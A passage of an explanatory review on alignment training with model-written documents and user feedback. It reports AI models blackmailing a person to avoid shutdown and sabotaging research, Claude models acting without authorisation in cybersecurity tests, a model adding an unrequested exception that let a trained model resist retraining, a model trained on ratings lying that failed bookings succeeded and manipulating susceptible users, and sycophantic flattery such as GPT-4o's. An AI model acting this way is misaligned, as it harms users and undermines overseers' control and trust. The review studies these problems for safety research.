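The simulator is also limited by the logs it learns from. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, after the dataset's creators had removed those that automatic filters marked as toxic. Its training data therefore includes few of the most hostile users, and none who were used to the much more capable assistants of 2026. As training changes the assistant, its replies become less like those in the logs, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a person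 would react to them. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations with the updated assistant, although this brings back some of the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

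## Synthetic documents that teach a model its principles

Text that teaches a model principles, and the reasons behind them, doesn't have to resemble real conversation, whereas a simulated user is only useful if it behaves somewhat like a real one. When Anthropic trained Claude on model-written advice, essays and stories of this kind, Claude behaved better in situations the text never mentioned. But the improvement carries over only partly, and a model that writes training text can pass on its flaws, including some that nobody could find by reading the text.

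### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an early form of the approach, using a constitution, or list of written principles for a model's behaviour. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. If a user asked how to read a partner's messages secretly, for example, the first answer might give instructions, and the rewritten one might refuse and explain that this would violate the partner's privacy. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices helped to train a reward model.

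People still judged which answers were more helpful, but nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless. The researchers wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. They also wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a request, because their previous one had often been evasive. A short list of principles is easier to inspect than thousands of raters' choices, and developers can change a principle without collecting new human labels.

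It was less clear whether principles learned this way would guide a model in situations the training hadn't covered. The first evidence from Anthropic's later models was discouraging.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email finds messages showing that someone is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed that person.

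Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when Claude was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This fits their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

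The researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of model-written examples, then tested whether each copy would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, where the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
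| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite (3 million) | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the test. Training on it helped surprisingly little. For the next sets, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the replies to behave in particular ways, such as being open and opposing deception, then deleted the instruction before training. In the best of these sets, the AI still made the right choice but explained why more often.

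In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that this set reduced misconduct to zero, but their detailed results imply about 1%. The advice set needed about a 28th as much data as the similar dilemmas.

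Most of the improvement came from the final rewrite, in which Claude checked each reply against the relevant part of the constitution and revised it to be better. Without it, the advice set did slightly worse than the plainest set of similar dilemmas (19% against 15%), so unfamiliar scenarios are not enough on their own. Kutasov and colleagues don't report rewriting the similar dilemmas this way, so better replies may explain much of why the advice set needed less data.

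Claude wrote both sides of these conversations, following the constitution and instructions from Anthropic's staff. The staff cared somewhat about realism, so they asked for shorter, messier user messages with less background, because Claude's simulated users wrote too tidily, like those in the previous section.

### Why practice on similar cases didn't carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment covering a broader range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in this assessment, but the model trained on the advice set had the best overall result.

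Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves 22% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and the test covers three of them. If training fixes its behavior in those three and nowhere else, the test result falls from 22% to zero, but the true average falls only to 21.3%. The developer also can no longer use the test as a warning sign of misbehavior in the other 97.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be a real example of this. Anthropic trained it on synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Those models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

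A model can pass the blackmail test by learning to recognise the scenario. If it learns instead that using private information to coerce someone is manipulative, it can apply this to cases that involve neither email nor a shutdown. This plausibly explains why reasons carry over better than examples of good conduct alone, but Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. Their tests concern serious misconduct, mostly by an AI acting on its own, so they are weak evidence about whether Claude now gives better advice to someone panicking about a presentation.

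### Essays and stories about a well-behaved AI

The researchers also trained models on documents written to look like ordinary pretraining text, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast with a sceptical view of AI progress, and wrote documents of each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude revised each document, and Claude scored the results so that the researchers could discard the weakest. Some documents included criticism of the constitution, as real commentary would.

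Other documents were short stories about an AI that behaves well. A story can describe a character's reasons and inner state as well as its actions. About 12,000 of the stories showed good "mental health", such as keeping calm in a difficult conversation or setting boundaries. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

In one experiment, training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%. These models started with less safety training than Sonnet 4, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. In another experiment, adding the 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have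 worked.

Training on essays taught the model the constitution's content better than training on chats containing the same information. The researchers think this is because models learn facts about the world from documents, and learn how an assistant talks from chats. If a model doesn't yet know the facts in a chat, it may learn that assistants make things up.

The benefits of the documents and of good example replies also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further. But the model had not fully adopted the character that the documents described. It gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks about a question than when they asked what the model itself thinks, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

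Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents about different model specs (a model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave), then gave the models identical alignment training. The models could adopt different values depending on the spec. A few examples of an assistant declining a request are consistent with many principles, and the documents seem to influence which of these the model applies elsewhere.

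### How far the improvement reaches

Nearly seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

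Both findings can be true. Kutasov and colleagues were reporting their best methods. Their first attempt, which used ten thousand examples of good conduct, failed in the way Lindsey describes and hardly changed behaviour on a very similar test. A method can also carry over better than the alternatives and still leave a lot of misconduct. With the documents, for example, about one test in five ended in blackmail. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

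In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems or the live internet during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes included poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The last is close to what the fictional dilemmas are meant to detect. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without the newer alignment training. But the incidents show that good results in fictional dilemmas don't guarantee good conduct in a long technical task.

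### Flaws that pass from one model to another

When a model writes the documents, its own leanings can end up in them. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would make a model accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude wrote the prompts for the documents and added an exception he hadn't requested, which allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The exception was in plain English, so a careful reader could find it. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it received, although the same method worked for other unusual beliefs. This is one person's anecdote, and the exception may not be the only reason for the failure.

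Subliminal learning is harder to detect. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student still sometimes expressed a fondness for cats and began answers with "Purrfect!"

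The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models. Cloud and colleagues found that it depended largely on the teacher and student sharing the same base model. A likely explanation is that a preference for cats slightly alters many of the teacher's internal settings, which influence the numbers it generates. A student with almost the same settings can match those numbers most easily by changing its settings in the same direction, which also gives it the preference.

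The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is correct, developers may be able to avoid the effect by training the whole model. The explanation is difficult to confirm for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Anthropic's method shares the main features of the cat experiment. Claude writes text to train Claude, often under an instruction that the researchers delete before training. Here the instruction describes good conduct, so subliminal learning could be part of why the method works, but no one has separated its effect from that of the reasoning in the text. The text could also pass on an unwanted trait in the same way, and a reviewer that checks only the visible content wouldn't catch it.

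Models trained on model-written text can also lose variety, and over several rounds this can become what is known as model collapse. Rare kinds of text are much more likely to disappear than common ones. Suppose 2% of human replies contain a joke, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 replies to train its successor. There is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of them contains a joke, which would leave the successor, and any model trained on its output, with no jokes to learn from.

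If every round of training also includes the original human replies, the jokes come back each time. In their 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues found that language models deteriorated much less over successive rounds when a tenth of the original human data stayed in the training set. This supports Lambert's view that mixing in human data largely prevents the problem.

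Anthropic's documents carry little risk of collapse, since even 350 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but the documents can still be repetitive. To force variety, the researchers used a long list of document types and, in their instructions, banned names that Claude used too often, including Chen, Sarah and Emily.

### Training only on synthetic examples

A 2024 essay, *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, proposes pretraining a model entirely on synthetic data in which AIs always behave well. Its title refers to Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat cleverly engineered ones. The argument starts with human text, which contains many examples of deception and selfishness. Later alignment training makes a model less likely to imitate them, but a suitable prompt can bring the behaviour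 back. On this view, a model that learned from the outset how a good AI behaves wouldn't need the later training.

The essay rejects the simplest version of the dataset, in which every character is selfless, because the model would then know nothing about real people. The revised dataset has two clearly marked kinds of text, one showing humans with all their usual faults and the other showing AIs that always act for the well-being of humanity. Whenever a person does something selfish that harms others, an AI narrator explains what is wrong with it. When the model is in use, the software starts it in its AI role and stops it if it tries to leave that role, except to quote a human.

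The author estimates that doing this for a human-level AI would take a quadrillion tokens, or about ten billion books. Paying people to write them would cost around $100 trillion. Having models write and repeatedly review them would cost about $40 billion at 2024 prices, compared with perhaps $100 billion for the training run.

Anthropic's results support parts of this plan. Training on stories and essays changed Claude's behaviour, more documents helped more, and the effect persisted through later training. The narrator's explanations are also a good idea, because Claude learned little from examples of good conduct that gave no reasons. Model collapse may be a smaller danger than the word "synthetic" suggests, because the plan would allow large amounts of real human writing in the dataset, with commentary added.

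Other results are evidence against replacing the usual training entirely. Training on documents alone left a substantial rate of blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning. Their largest experiments used about one three-millionth of the text the proposal calls for, and added it to a model that had already learned from ordinary human writing. The plan also depends on a model staying firmly in its AI role, which can be less stable than it looks. Claude's behaviour changed with the name of the AI in the scenario, and its answers changed when a question was about Claude instead of "you".

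The biggest weakness is that the model writing the dataset is expected to be imperfectly aligned. Repeated checks are meant to remove its mistakes, but reviewing models of the same kind may miss them, and reading the documents can't reveal traits they pass on subliminally.

The essay also suggests having several trained models check one another. If each of three models goes wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will go wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. A commenter objected that the errors wouldn't be independent, because all the models would have learned from the same flawed data. If they shared every error, the majority would be wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single model. The author conceded this, but replied that any method relying on human input has the same problem, and that the first model need only be good enough to help correct the next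 dataset. The commenter doubted that it would be much help with faults it had learned as correct.

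## GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Unlike the synthetic documents in the previous section, these ratings come from people who wanted something from the conversation, and they cost OpenAI almost nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. Later experiments help explain how this can happen, and suggest that user ratings are still useful if developers give them little weight and test the resulting model in other ways.

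### How the update reached users

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that GPT-4o's reinforcement learning used several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

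The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The ratings are the most likely cause, but this is not proven, because neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between two replies, and how much they used the model. This trial was a poor check on the new reward because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them.

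The best warning came from employees who tried the model by hand. Some of these expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the model because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

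OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure this.

### How a small change in weights can tip a model

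OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on thumbs. If thumbs have the weight w and quality has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

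The totals are equal when w is one third, and above that the flattering reply has the higher total. Training can turn a small difference in totals into a large change in behaviour. The last column of the table uses the idealised formula from the section on the three psychiatrists, with both replies equally likely at the start and a strong push towards high scores (β = 50).

| Weight on thumbs | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after training |
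|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 99% |

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 more than triples the share of flattering replies, even though users' opinions of the two replies stay the same. Something similar could explain why several adjustments that each looked harmless had such a visible effect together.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training optimizes weakly for the score, it makes sycophancy more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. When it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can have the same effect, even if correcting replies score higher on average.

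The researchers also checked how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less often on the rest.

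So a reward model can score agreement more highly even without thumbs data. But Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as is always the case with thumbs ratings. They reason that someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing replies that agree with a false belief, but they did not train a model with this penalty. In the invented example, at a weight of 0.4, a penalty of 0.04 would return flattery to its original level of half the replies. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

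### Training on simulated users' approval

Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took the mechanism to an extreme in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings of its own conversations. The users were all simulated, mostly by another copy of the same model, and asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and political questions.

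At first, every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model began encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal-problem conversations susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour is easy to miss, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also did no worse than the original on standard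 tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about them, while users who rate a reply have often just told the model a lot about themselves.

Two safeguards gave limited protection. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

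These results show that a model can learn targeted manipulation from ratings, but not how often this would happen with real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, and they considered such feedback realistic only for a minority of users. The models were also small and are now old.

### How real people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of flattery on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

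Participants rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. But those replies also left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make up.

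However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint with the same title that they told the flattering chatbot in the third experiment to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other chatbot to treat them as unjustified. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that received no advice. People may have disliked the criticism as much as they liked the praise, and the criticism may have made them more willing to apologise. The main results also concern what people said they would do, not what they later did.

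*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with a comparison closer to the choice a developer faces. In it, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without talking to a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

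The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it still gave them useful information. The more sycophantic version had almost no effect on the gap.

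The two studies are compatible if people prefer approval to disapproval but don't want much more flattery than current models provide. The subject probably matters too, since a person has more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a stock-market forecast. Both studies asked every participant for a rating, whereas a chatbot's ratings come only from users who choose to give one, and those users may react differently to flattery.

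### Later uses of user ratings

OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as "often useful" after the incident. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, shows how training on a similar signal can help and harm a chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

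In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model started ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts made up about 9% and 23% of the total weight in the two versions, below the one-third threshold in the invented example, but the figures are not directly comparable because Meta applied each reward to a different set of prompts.

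The reward model was more convincing as a measuring tool. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it to decide whether to release a model, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts mainly reflect a positive tone. Users also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model tended to give good refusals low scores.

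Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. Some users instead show what they think of a reply in their next message, as the next section describes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to examine whether users like conversations with Claude that may be bad for them. A model classified more than 500,000 rated conversations to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, such as when Claude confirmed that people were persecuting the user or wrote every message in a romance. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

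That does not prove that users rewarded the harmful part. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and people discussing their private lives may give higher ratings for other reasons, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't follow users after the conversation. In a separate analysis, they found people who had sent messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If those people had given a thumbs-up before sending the message, the rating would not have reflected their regret.

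### Sycophancy in newer models

Models were still sycophantic in late 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Companies' first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

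The Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study with a less reassuring conclusion. Nearly half of the weaknesses it tracked in language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown worse. The studies may disagree because Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments in a single first reply, which would miss a model that gives way when a user objects.

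Neither result shows how much user ratings contribute to the problem. Companies rarely disclose how much weight they give these ratings, and Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that other preference data can also produce sycophancy.

### What approval in the moment can reveal

A thumbs-down is good evidence that something went wrong. A user can tell when code doesn't run, when a reply isn't the length they asked for, or when they wanted an answer and got a lecture. A developer could use thumbs-downs to find conversations to review, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. The review matters because a user may also give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal or an unwelcome fact.

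Users can't report errors they can't notice. Someone who asks about a drug dose may approve of a confident wrong answer, and the simulated travellers gave good ratings because they could not see that their bookings had failed. Flattery can be equally hard to spot. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

Users also give a thumbs-up before they know how the advice turned out. A person panicking about tomorrow's presentation may approve of a reply that says they'll be wonderful, then find out the next day that they should have rehearsed. Asking for a second rating after the presentation would help, though many people would not answer and some would still misjudge what caused the outcome.

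Measuring whether users come back is easier, but it is not a good substitute. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher for the flattering chatbot. A count of returning users can include both people who found that the advice worked and people who have come to depend on the praise.

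## Training on follow-up messages in real chat logs

Few users press a thumbs button, but many send another message, which often shows what was wrong with the last reply. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models on these follow-ups from real chat logs. Most of the models improved, though often only slightly, and much of the gain depended on careful filtering. The largest gap in the logs, which filtering cannot fix, is that users say nothing about many of the bad replies they receive.

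### Two public collections and their users

Developers keep most of their users' conversations private, so outside researchers depend heavily on two public collections. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe the collection used for most of this research, including the best simulated user in Suh and colleagues' study. Zhao's team offered two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, to users who agreed to let the team publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. GPT-3.5 gave the replies in 76% of the conversations and GPT-4 in the rest.

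*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. The site offered 25 models, but nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4.

Most of these visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and many asked about programming. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial and explicit prompts early on. WildChat's users more often brought tasks of their own, but they were unusual too. Zhao and colleagues think most had ties to the IT community, and others followed links on Reddit. Automatic filters marked about 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content,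 perhaps because the service required no account. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring the logs, reports a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version of WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over the six-month study, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks. In WildChat, their share fell from 32% to 17%. WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users, and some of its later "conversations" were batches of near-identical prompts that probably came from software. Copilot's users may not be typical either, because it was part of a search engine, which would explain some of the factual questions.

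Both collections also predate today's models, and people who started with a much stronger model may phrase requests differently and complain about different things. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

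### What a follow-up can reveal

The simplest way to train on a chat log is to imitate its replies, and this once worked. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on WildChat, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard test, slightly above the 6.26 scored by Meta's chat version. But when another group trained the newer Qwen3-4B on WildChat replies in 2026, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The old replies are now worse than what a small model can write itself, so the useful part of the log is the users' messages.

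A developer has to infer what the user's next message indicates about the reply, because the user did not mean that message as a rating. For example, the user panicking about tomorrow's presentation might receive a two-week practice plan.

| The user's next message | What a developer could infer |
|---|---|
| "Thanks, that helps" | The reply was good, or at least seemed so |
| "It's tomorrow, I don't have two weeks" | The reply was bad, and a better one would fit into an evening |
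| "That's useless" | The reply was bad, for an unknown reason |
| The first message again in other words | The reply probably missed the point |
| "What if I forget my words?" | Either interest in the plan or a gap in it |
| "Write a birthday card for my sister" | Almost nothing |
| No further message | Almost nothing |

### Why estimates of feedback differ

Researchers' estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, and it labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from both collections by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found a share between these two.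 The table gives the shares for WildChat alone, some calculated from the papers' counts.

| Study | Who labelled the messages | Dissatisfaction | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4% | 1% |
| Peng and colleagues | An open OpenAI model | 17% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36% | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers | 92% for both together, with praise rare | |

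Part of the difference comes from which conversations the researchers chose. The 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled contained about six user messages each, compared with an average of about 2.5 for the whole collection. Their conversations from the other collection came from an earlier dataset of messages that contained feedback, so these were bound to include some.

Long conversations contain more feedback because satisfied users tend to leave, while those who stay are often still trying to get a usable answer. Jin and colleagues found that attempts to correct or refine a request made up 27% of all user messages in multi-turn conversations, but 83% of those after the fifth turn.

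The definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues counted a reworded request, or a request for missing information, as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues told their model to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong. When they built their training data, they also counted a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction. "What if I forget my words?" could therefore count as a complaint in one dataset and as approval in the other, so a developer's choice of definition can reverse what the model learns from it.

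### Labelling praise and complaints

One method labels each follow-up as praise or complaint, then trains the model to make praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. But Liu and colleagues found that some users praised the model for answering an inappropriate request, or to encourage it to go further. In both WildChat and Zheng and colleagues' collection, the requests that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. These requests were also the lowest in quality in Zheng and colleagues' collection, but the highest in WildChat. Praise from people with a real task is probably more trustworthy than praise from people testing a model's limits.

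Complaints can mislead in the same direction, because users also object when a model rightly refuses. Before training a reward model called WildReward, Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases, and it found only 572, about 0.3% of a dataset of 186,000 replies. Correcting these labels raised the share of cases in which the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But for harmless requests, it also lowered how often the reward model favoured the helpful reply, from 97% to 72%.

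Most reward models learn from pairs of replies, but a log usually contains only one reply to each message. WildReward instead learned from four levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection (1) to explicit praise (4), after the researchers had discarded the neutral follow-ups. It estimates the probability that a reply belongs above each of the lower three levels, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

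If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, a little above the middle of the scale.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the larger version of WildReward chose the better reply 86% of the time, while seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 89% or more. But WildReward had the highest score, 69.7%, on a test of whether a reward model can ignore length and style. This is encouraging because paid raters tend to reward both, while users who need a working answer may be less impressed by a long reply that is wrong.

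Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. Most of the gain depended on having the model write new replies for scoring throughout training. With replies written beforehand, the average reached only 58.6.

### Rewriting the reply to meet the complaint

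Reducing a complaint to a label discards most of the information in it. Someone who writes "it's tomorrow, I don't have two weeks" has also explained what a good reply would look like. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new reply to match. The old and new replies formed a preference pair. Because some users wanted harmful content, they also instructed GPT-4 to keep the new reply safe.

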